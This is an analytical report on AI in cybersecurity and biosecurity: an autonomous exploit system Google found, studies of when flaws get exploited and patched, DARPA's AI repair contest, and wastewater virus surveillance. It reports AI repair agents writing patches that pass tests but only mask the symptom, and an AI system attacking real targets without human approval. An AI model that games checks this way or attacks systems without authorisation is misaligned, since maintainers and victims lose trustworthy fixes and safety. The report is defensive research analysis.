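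Attempts became common on the day of the patch, and Amazon called the flaws "broadly exploited", but the evidence does not show that many servers were compromised. Dataminr research, relayed in Lebanon24's *احذروا.. ثغرات خطيرة تهدد مستخدمي الانترنت!*, described the early activity as scanning, information gathering and exploits that did not work, with no known break-ins. The first confirmed success came after the patch, on a decoy server run by the researcher Adel Karimi. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped most of WannaCry's damage in 2017, agreed with Karimi's finding. But Karimi had set up the server to favor the attacker, so the result does not show how reliable the exploit would be against an ordinary website.

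Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days of the patch. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them, according to Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Defenders still had to test or dismiss each one while looking for real attacks. The broken exploits may also have slowed attackers who downloaded them and wasted time on them.

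The PaperCut and PHP cases suggest quite different speeds for AI-assisted attacks. An attacker with AI agents broke into a real PaperCut server in four hours. A much larger group apparently had similar tools for the PHP flaw, but at first produced mostly useless exploits. How hard a flaw is to exploit still matters a lot, and counting published exploits exaggerates the danger when nobody checks whether they work.

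### What Google found in exploit_agent

The PaperCut attacker chose the flaws and directed the work. On November 16, Google reported exploit_agent, a system meant to run without human direction. It connects several language models, some from AI companies and some running on local machines, and watches popular web applications for new patches. When one appears, the system looks for the flaw that the patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. None of these steps requires human approval.

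Google found it on a server that also held data stolen from victims. Other scripts there guessed passwords, installed hidden programs for controlling a web server and removed similar programs left by rival attackers. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator is described as Russian-speaking because comments in the files were in Russian, but Otto notes that Google did not name a group or a state.

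The existence of an autonomous attack system and a server full of stolen data does not prove that the system stole the data. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly establish that any exploit from exploit_agent led to the theft. The operator could have used the password-guessing scripts or a human-written exploit instead. Google also did not disclose which organizations were affected or how many.

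Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further in an interview for Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She called the system the first case Google had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence to gain unauthorized access to organizations. Google may have evidence for this that it has not published. A comment in the configuration file, quoted by Help Net Security, calls the system an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests that its operator was still testing it. The published evidence shows that someone built an automatic patch-to-attack system and pointed it at real targets, but its success rate is unknown.

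### Time to exploit and time to patch

*Time to exploit* is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Some accounts of Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 put the average for 2025 at seven days after disclosure, while others put it at seven days before. Seven days before is much more likely to be right, because a writer repeating the figure is far more likely to drop a minus sign than to add one by accident.

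A few zero-days exploited long before disclosure can pull the average below zero, even when defenders have time to patch most flaws. An average of minus seven days therefore does not mean that attackers usually strike a week before disclosure. For example, if attackers first used three flaws 60 days before disclosure, 10 days after it and 29 days after it, the average would be minus seven days, even though two of the three attacks came after disclosure.

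PaperCut shows a second problem with time to exploit, which is that the date of the first attack is a poor guide to when most of the harm occurs, much as with the phf flaw in 1996. PaperCut's time to exploit is negative because attackers were already using the flaws when the company announced them, yet all 440 of the compromised installations GreyNoise reported were breached after the patch. For PHP, the figure depends on whether a failed attempt counts as use. Counting from the patch, it is minus four days if we include the failed attempt of October 17, but positive if we wait for the first confirmed success.

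Exploited zero-days seem to be getting more common. Otto reports that Google counted a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026, then 22 in August, though a single month could be an outlier. Google also found that disclosures and exploits in general nearly doubled between January and August, so defenders have many more patches to install.

The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the shrinking time between a flaw's disclosure and its first attack, makes the trend look dramatic. Attackers may well be getting faster, but the site's most recent averages will tend to be too low because they don't yet include the slow cases. A flaw published last month might first be attacked a year from now, and it won't count toward the average until then. Charts of this kind also leave out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

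Figures for the *time to patch* come from different organizations and flaws. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches is widely cited as showing that the median rose from 32 days to 43. Part of that rise could come from a change in which flaws the figures cover, so the increase is weaker evidence than the general level. Both medians are far longer than the four days before the PaperCut attacker began. Half of the patches took longer than the 43-day median, and if the median counts only completed repairs, it leaves out flaws that nobody fixed.

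Mandiant's figure and Verizon's describe different sets of flaws, and one is an average while the other is a median, so subtracting Mandiant's from Verizon's does not establish a 50-day window. Subtraction makes sense only when both figures describe the same flaw. Even then, the result depends on which attack and how much coverage we count, as the PaperCut case shows.

### Small and older organizations

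*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls poorly defended companies *trailing-edge organizations*. They depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Weak defenses can be a reasonable risk for such a company, since an attacker may not bother with it if it has little worth stealing.

AI makes the gamble worse by reducing the cost of each additional attack. Suppose that breaking into a small school takes $500 of a skilled criminal's time and earns $200 on average, so no rational criminal would try. If AI agents reduce the cost to $20, the same school becomes a profitable target. These numbers are invented, but the PaperCut attack fits the argument. GreyNoise describes it as opportunistic, and in one case the attacker took full control of an American high school's network seven minutes after getting in.

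The paper also argues that catching up with today's best defenders will not solve the problem for these organizations, because attacks will come sooner than they do now. Catching up would already be difficult for a company with one part-time administrator.

Old versions are another obstacle. When PaperCut released its second set of patches, 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations that Huntress tracked were running version 23 or older, which had no patch. Their owners had to upgrade the whole program, which is more work and more likely to cause problems than a small fix. Some of the PaperCut victims had also left flaws from 2021 unpatched, and the attacker used these to take over their networks.

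The same thing happened with PHP. According to Hacktron, the project released no fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3. For versions 7.4 to 8.1 it published only source code changes, intended for people who can build PHP themselves, though some Linux suppliers offer ready-made packages. Many owners don't know they have PHP, because it is inside another product. The forensics expert Hal Pomeranz told Help Net Security that many such installations "will never be patched". For those installations the deployment lag never ends, and the patch's only effect is to inform attackers about the flaw.

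### Containment, restricted access and automatic updates

If attackers need four hours and patching takes 43 days, cutting that to 30 days leaves most of the window open. Eurasia Review therefore argues that organizations should focus on what they can protect before the patch is ready. They should decide in advance who may cut off an exposed system, allow remote access only where someone needs it, and limit how far an intruder can get from one machine.

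In its first warning, a day before any patch and four days before the mass attack, PaperCut asked customers to limit web access to trusted addresses. A school that followed this advice would have been out of reach of most outsiders, even if it was running a version with no patch. In at least one other case, the attacker was stopped by a Cloudflare *web application firewall*, which inspects requests and blocks dangerous ones before they reach the server. Cloudflare also set up rules against the known PHP attacks for all its customers, including those who pay nothing. One company could therefore protect many small websites without any action by their owners, as internet providers had by blocking Slammer in 2003.

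Restrictions have drawbacks too. A print server usually doesn't need to be reachable from the open internet, but a public website does. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations that could not fix PHP promptly to consider taking the system offline. Taking a hospital's appointment site offline could do almost as much harm as an attack. Firewall rules can miss a new version of an exploit. Restrictions also don't remove an attacker who got in earlier, so the owner still has to check accounts, passwords and settings.

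Automatic updates shorten the delay between a patch's release and its installation, as they did for home computers after the early worms. A cloud provider can shorten it further by patching one system for all its customers. A bad update is an especially serious risk in factories and utilities. PaperCut released improved patches within a day of the first set, so an organization that installed the first set and stopped checking would have missed them. Automatic updates would have installed both sets, but only on versions that PaperCut still patched.

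## Automated repair: the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and after

An automatic update can only install a patch that somebody has already written. AI already finds flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can fix them, as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows. Defenders would gain a lot from AI that could also write patches, if people could trust the patches without spending hours checking each one.

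### What a repair has to do

Suppose an image viewer sets aside memory for 100 pixels because a file's header gives that number, but the file contains 200. The viewer writes the extra pixels over whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those pixels carefully may be able to take control of the program. Programmers call this a *buffer overflow*.

A repair system first has to reproduce the flaw, usually by making a file that crashes the viewer. It then has to find the cause, which may be far from the line where the crash happened, and write a change, such as a check on the number of pixels. Running the bad file again shows whether the change prevents that crash. The system also has to show that no other file can trigger the same flaw, that legitimate images still open correctly and that the change adds no new flaws.

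An attacker has much less to check than a defender, because an exploit either gives control of the machine or it doesn't. When a repair stops a crash, it may have fixed the flaw or merely blocked the one file that triggered it. A project's own tests help, but they cover only the uses its developers thought to test. Attackers also have some trouble checking their work, since an intruder who wants to stay hidden can't easily tell whether an alarm has gone off.

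The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the near term, partly because defenders' checking, coordination and patch installation are hard to speed up. It also says that AI could eventually favor defenders with enough investment.

### The final of August 2025

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyzed the finalists' code and the organizers' records. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they write frankly about the winner's failures.

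The seven systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers took real open-source programs written in C and Java, such as curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, and planted flaws in them. They modeled most of these on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that a language model could not recall the answer. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others only a recent change to one.

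Systems earned up to two points for showing that a flaw was real and up to six for a working patch. They could earn up to seven more by correctly linking their findings about the same flaw, but they lost points for a wrong link. Late submissions earned less, and a high rate of wrong answers reduced the total. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers also checked patches by hand afterwards, so a patch had to do more than stop the crash and pass the tests.

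Between them, the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) carries a correction to the number of planted flaws, which changes the percentages:

| Seven systems combined | Flaws | Share of 70, the first count | Share of 63, the corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
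| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the first key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, credit "one AI system" with finding 77% of the vulnerabilities and patching 61%. Those percentages are the combined results of all seven systems divided by the old count, as in the slides of Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. No single system found all 54. Even the winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, failed on every task from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents in which rival systems found flaws. DARPA's corrected article also mistakenly gives 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified"; the correct figure is 80% (43 out of 54).

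Teams improved greatly after the August 2024 semifinal, when they found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. But many of the flaws in the final were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it fails, and found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Language models were most useful when a task pointed to a recent code change or when an input had to follow complicated rules to reach the faulty code.

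Reliability mattered as much as skill. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. The second- and third-place systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. A defender running such a system unattended would face the same kind of breakdown.

### Real flaws, costs and later use

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11, and the slides show that all 11 patches were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which were not security problems. Apache POI, for example, warns its users to expect errors of any type when they open a document, so an input that only causes an error doesn't count as a vulnerability.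 Developers had already fixed some of the other issues.

The slides define DARPA's widely quoted cost of about $152 as the cost of one successful task of any kind, including proving that a flaw exists or judging somebody else's report, so it is not the price of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched, 43 of them planted and 11 real. One reliable system might spend less per flaw, since the seven often repaired the same ones, but the figure leaves out two years of development work.

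All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, and DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered another $1.4 million for using them on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000 of that money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, Woeste reports. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36, or 58% of the 62. That is far above the 12% for Anthropic's reports, though maintainers can handle 62 reports much more easily than 5,000.

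The released systems were hard for other people to use because many depended on the contest's cloud setup. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes OSS-CRS, a framework that lets the systems run elsewhere and work together. Team Atlanta used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of the flaws had fixes by the time Woeste wrote.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often patches that pass automatic checks are wrong. They gave two general repair agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Security experts then read the agents' patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The experts judged 20 of 53 patches (38%) from Anthropic's Claude Code to be wrong, and 26 of 57 (46%) from a simpler agent called MultiRetrieval.

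Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, agents often handled an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches fixed one route to the flaw but missed another. One patch made an image library produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, which its tests did not detect, and another stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak.

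The two highest-scoring teams in the final did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the program again, or had a language model criticize the change. Diecks reports that the developers of OSS-CRS reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20 to 40% of them wrong, even though all had passed the automatic checks. Choosing among patches from several systems helped, but the patches still needed human review.

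An error rate of 20% is hard to tolerate because the bad patches look right and pass the tests. To catch them, a maintainer may have to understand the flaw almost as well as someone writing the repair from scratch. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues used AI tools from 2025, and current models may make fewer mistakes.

Companies have nevertheless started to offer automated repair widely. Popa and Flynn (2025) announced in *Introducing CodeMender* that Google DeepMind's repair agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. CodeMender uses a debugger and fuzzing to look for the cause of a vulnerability, and a second model compares the old and new code to check for unwanted changes. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. The 72 fixes include only successful patches, and Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches reviewers or maintainers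 rejected.

In July 2026 Google opened CodeMender to business customers as a preview. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) say in *Now in preview* that it attacks a test copy of the program to confirm each flaw, and that the customer's developers must approve every patch. Eight days later Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that C and C++ projects can now receive a proposed patch with the report of a memory flaw. Google's engineers check these patches during the trial, and Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

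OpenAI began private tests of a similar agent, Aardvark, in 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 10,561 high-severity findings in projects including OpenSSH, PHP and Chromium. This count is not evidence that the agent's proposed fixes are correct.

### Attacking agents against defending agents

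A repair also has to work while people are using the program, and sometimes while somebody is attacking it. The 15-minute contests in *Cybersecurity AI* tested this in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. Each match had two teams with identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. That gave 46 results for each role:

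| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opposing machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defending agent patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

When a patch alone counted as success, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Their lead disappeared when services also had to stay available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something that had worked before.

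The stricter results leave open whether attack or defense is easier. With only 46 teams, the data fit anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders who kept their services running to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The conditions were also uneven, because defenders started with full control of their machines while attackers got only an address. Both sides sometimes needed human help. Alias Robotics, one of the organizations behind the study, makes the agent software the study tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such software. Still, the drop from 25 successes to 11 is a good reason to distrust any measure of automated defense that ignores whether the service still works.

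### Removing whole classes of flaws

Defenders can avoid some of this checking by making a type of flaw impossible, or at least harmless, throughout a program. C and C++ let a program write outside the memory it has set aside, as the image viewer did. A *memory-safe language* prevents this. Rust, for example, rejects many dangerous programs before they can run and adds checks that stop the others if they try to write outside that memory. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in marked sections, which still need careful review.

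Google reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Android's developers achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. This can work because new code tends to contain the most flaws, while people gradually find and fix those in older code.

The July 2026 port to Rust of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, replaced existing code, which is more ambitious than patching it. AI could make such ports much cheaper, but a port, like a patch, has to preserve everything that users rely on, including behavior that no test covers, and it has to do so across the whole program.

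Old C code can also be protected with less work. Google had CodeMender add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library, so that the *compiler*, which turns source code into a working program, would insert memory checks. Attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts, permanently unexploitable. A failed check generally stops the program, so an attacker might still be able to crash it.

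Memory-safe languages still allow many other kinds of mistakes. Java is memory-safe, but the organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 23 flaws in Java programs, including endless loops and file names that lead a program into folders it should not touch.

*Formal verification* can cover more kinds of mistake. Engineers write a precise *specification* of what the program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas a test tries only selected inputs. Software can check each step of the proof, so defenders can tell whether they have succeeded almost as clearly as attackers can, and AI-written proofs could be useful even when nobody trusts the AI.

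The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. To exclude that program, the engineer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Real specifications are much longer, so an omission can be harder to see.

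Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside the verified code. In 2009, researchers completed a proof for seL4, the small central part of an operating system. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. It covered about 8,700 lines of C, whereas Wireshark has about 4.9 million lines. For now, proofs make most sense for small, critical components, such as the code that keeps one program from reading another's data.

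### Old equipment and stolen passwords

None of these methods helps a machine that nobody can update. Hospitals, factories and utilities often run customized equipment, for which patches are hard to test and may be impossible to install. Some devices contain only machine code, which AI models analyze less well than the source code that programmers write. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to analyze medical devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its work with the US health department has fixed many flaws, but other operators have been slow to accept help. Theori, which came third in the final, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organizations. Some of the others thought their own security staff were sufficient, and some wanted help but could not get permission.

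Repairing software flaws usually doesn't stop an intruder who signs in with an employee's stolen password, because the software is working as intended. Exploits started 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, so repairing all of those flaws in time would still have left about two-thirds of the intrusions. Repair does matter when the flaw is in the second login check that can make a stolen password useless. The suspected AI-built zero-day of May 2026 let anyone with a valid password skip that check.

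## Metagenomic surveillance against AI help for biological attackers

Software engineers can start repairing a flaw as soon as somebody reports it, but a biological attack might use an unknown virus, and doctors could mistake its first victims for flu patients. *Metagenomic sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without targeting a particular organism, might reveal such a virus sooner. Whether this defense arrives in time depends on when AI becomes useful to biological attackers, and that date is hard to establish.

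### Test scores, novices and experts

AI models did well on written biology tests before anyone had shown that they help people in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which places the new AI model it describes among the best performers on the test.

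Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models had already outperformed experts on several biology tests by 2025. But a virologist wrote each question, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or recognize a wrong answer.

Hong and colleagues tested beginners directly, in the largest public trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five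 tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

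The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result makes it unlikely that AI gave novices a very large benefit in mid-2025, but it does not show that AI was useless to them.

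Participants' records suggest some reasons for the small effect. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences in one task, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI, so the funder had little opportunity to influence the main finding.

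A real attacker would have a harder job than the participants, who did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and much better models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

Experts may benefit more than novices because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers. These were legitimate projects, so they do not measure how much sooner a hostile expert would succeed. But the same proportional gain would add more to an expert's chance of success. If AI multiplied everyone's chance by 1.42, a novice's would rise from 5% to about 7%, and an expert's from 50% to 71%.

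Developers took precautions before the evidence was clear. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such a result can justify precautions, but it is much weaker evidence than a demonstration of the danger, so these classifications don't show when attackers first gained a useful capability.

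### From a sewage sample to an alert

Most disease monitoring uses PCR, which copies and detects a specific piece of genetic material. PCR is sensitive and precise, but someone has to choose the target first. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) describe how their company, Biobot, used metagenomic sequencing during the 2026 World Cup to look for viruses that nobody had specified in advance.

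Targeted monitoring can miss even a disease it is meant to find. In July 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that wastewater testing had failed to detect a type of measles that caused about 5 to 10% of American cases in 2025. Officials later released a modified procedure that detected it better, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*.

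Metagenomic surveillance can use several kinds of samples. Sewage covers a whole city, including people who never see a doctor, but contains very little of any one virus. Aircraft toilet waste covers travelers, and early results suggest that more of its genetic material comes from people and their viruses than in sewage. Nasal swabs need less sequencing, but staff have to collect them from individuals. The CDC's traveler program already collects swabs and aircraft waste, according to rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*. Hospitals could also sequence samples from patients with unexplained illnesses.

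A sequencing machine then produces *reads*, the sequences of short fragments of the genetic material. Software compares the reads with known genomes and sets aside those that match harmless organisms, such as bacteria that live in sewers. This removes nearly all the reads. In the wastewater studies that the Nucleic Acid Observatory analyzed, typically only 2.5 to 18 reads per million came from viruses that infect people. The Observatory, which designs early-warning systems for new pathogens, is now called SecureBio Detection and is part of the nonprofit SecureBio.

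The software searches the remaining reads for signs of danger. One sign is a read that joins part of a known human virus to genetic material that does not belong there, which suggests engineering. Another is a sequence whose share of the reads keeps growing, as it would if infections were multiplying. Checking for growth can work even if the sequence matches nothing in any database, but it requires several samples over time.

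A single read is too short to show what the whole virus is, so analysts try to recover the surrounding genome from other reads that overlap it. SecureBio (2025) reported that its software did this very well with a suspicious read that combined SARS-CoV-2 with a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories often use.

Laboratories should then take another sample and confirm the finding by a different method, such as a PCR test for the suspicious sequence. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends this for any unexpected signal. Officials can't have much confidence in an alert until these checks are done, and even then they may have no identified patient.

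The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a respiratory virus that differs by 15% from known flu strains appearing in the sewage of three large American cities. An AI system flags it as a possible new threat, and someone has to decide whom to warn and what to ask hospitals to do. The center warns that without rules and staff for those decisions, the technology could become "an expensive data generator."

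### How many reads come from a virus

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, worked out how much of a virus to expect in sewage. They define *RA(1%)*, where RA stands for relative abundance. For a short-lived infection such as flu, it is the expected share of all reads that come from the virus when 1% of the population catches it in a week. At low infection rates the share rises in proportion, so

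**expected virus reads = total reads × RA(1%) × percentage of people newly infected that week**

For SARS-CoV-2, the study compared three American datasets collected between 2020 and 2022. Its estimates of RA(1%) ranged from 3.8 in ten billion to 2.4 in ten million. If 1% of a city caught the virus in a week, a billion reads from its sewage would contain about 240 virus reads by the highest estimate and probably none by the lowest. If 0.1% caught it, even the highest estimate would give about 24.

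That is a difference of more than 600-fold for the same virus at the same infection rate. Rainwater dilutes sewage, viruses decay on the way to the treatment plant, and laboratories prepare samples differently. The study could not separate these causes, but laboratories control some of them, so better methods might make surveillance much cheaper.

Grimm and colleagues turned the estimates into costs. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its reads had accumulated, and asked how much weekly sequencing would achieve this before a given share of the local population had been infected. The costs are for one site for a year:

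| Virus and share infected at detection | Cheapest dataset | Middle dataset | Most expensive dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, 0.01% | $1.98 million | $7.87 million | over $1 billion |

Norovirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhea, is cheaper to find because it spreads mainly through feces and is abundant in sewage. A respiratory virus is a better model for many feared pandemics but is much harder to detect in sewage. Flu was so rare in the sequencing data that the researchers could often set only an upper limit on its share.

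Laboratories can use chemical probes to pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. In two of the datasets, probes for about 40 respiratory viruses cut the cost of finding SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% to $69,100 and $287,000 a year. These savings apply to viruses similar enough to those the probes target, but the probes may make an unexpected virus harder to detect.

The costs come from published price lists and are probably too high for late 2026, because sequencing has become cheaper. They also depend on the chosen threshold of 100 reads. A threshold of ten would require only a tenth as much sequencing. One distinctive read might be enough to recognize measles, but analysts would want many more before announcing an unknown virus.

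### What ten times more sequencing gains

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, and the time they take to double stays roughly constant. The number of virus reads depends on the amount of sequencing multiplied by the number of infections. If a laboratory sequences *k* times as much, it therefore collects the same number of virus reads when there are only 1/*k* as many infections. With a doubling time of *T* days, the epidemic was at that earlier stage *T* × log₂(*k*) days before:

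**days gained ≈ T × log₂(k)**

Doubling the amount of sequencing allows an outbreak to be detected earlier by one doubling time, the time infections take to double. Ten times as much sequencing gains about 3.3 doubling times, because log₂(10) is about 3.3. If infections double every three days, that is about ten days.

A hundredfold increase gains about 20 days. In a city of a million people, it means detecting the virus after 100 infections instead of 10,000 (0.01% instead of 1% in the cost table). For SARS-CoV-2 in the cheapest dataset, this earlier detection costs an extra $1.8 million a year per site, even in years when no new virus appears.

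Faster processing can be a cheaper way to gain time. If infections double every three days, they will have multiplied fivefold by the time an alert arrives seven days after sampling. Cutting the delay to three days would gain four days, as much as sequencing two and a half times as deeply. A laboratory would need both faster processing and deeper sequencing to find a fast-growing outbreak while it is still small.

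The formula leaves out several difficulties. If a laboratory samples once a week, more sequencing cannot find a virus that arrived the day after the last sample. When the expected number of virus reads is low, sequencing may by chance yield none. A small sample may contain so little virus that deeper sequencing only reads the same fragments again. More reads also mean more false alarms to investigate. Sequencing a city's sewage cannot detect an outbreak until it reaches that city.

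The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* compares two ways of spending about $1 million a year to look for obviously engineered viruses. A weekly wastewater program spends most of the money on deep sequencing, while a swab program spends most of it on collecting swabs but can sequence them daily because they don't need to be sequenced as deeply.

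### The networks in late 2026

The largest public collection of this kind of wastewater data comes from the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs (CASPER), an American network that includes SecureBio and several university laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, with about a billion pairs of reads each. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. Over the two years to December 2025, they averaged fewer than one sample each every two weeks, although some may have joined late.

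CASPER's depth can be compared with the earlier cost study's estimates of the reads needed to detect SARS-CoV-2 once 1% of the population is infected. These were 430 million a week in the cheapest dataset, 1.7 billion in the middle one and 260 billion in the most expensive. A billion reads a week would therefore detect the virus at roughly 0.4% in the first case and 1.7% in the second, but never in the third. CASPER's newer laboratory methods may well do better, but a billion reads a week is not obviously enough to catch a new respiratory virus very early.

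The US also has a much broader wastewater system, which the CDC has run since 2020. It covers more than 1,300 treatment sites and 147 million people, but it mainly tests for chosen diseases. The table shows how far this system is ahead of the metagenomic programs in coverage:

| Program | What it looks for | Coverage or stage | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's national wastewater system | Mainly chosen diseases | 147 million people | About $125 million a year, with a proposed cut to $25 million |
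| CASPER | Any virus it can sequence | 13 million people | Philanthropy and government contracts |
| CDC's Biothreat Radar | Known and unknown pathogens | Planned, including at ports of entry | Part of the CDC's request for fiscal 2027 |
| Britain's wastewater program | A range of emerging pathogens | In development since August 2025 | UK Integrated Security Fund |

The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* is the source for the national system's coverage and proposed cut. The system's funding has been unstable. It had relied on temporary COVID-19 money, and a spending law signed on February 3, 2026 seemed to avert a crisis for that fiscal year, according to Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026). In April, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) joined other organizations in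 asking Congress to give the system at least $120 million for the following year, roughly its current funding. ASM warned that the country could lose the system after September 30 without new money.

Two senators, one from each party, proposed a law in March to expand the program. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* also reports an estimate by the research organization RAND that the system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic as large as COVID-19. The estimate assumes that such a pandemic happens, so it does not measure the system's value in an average year.

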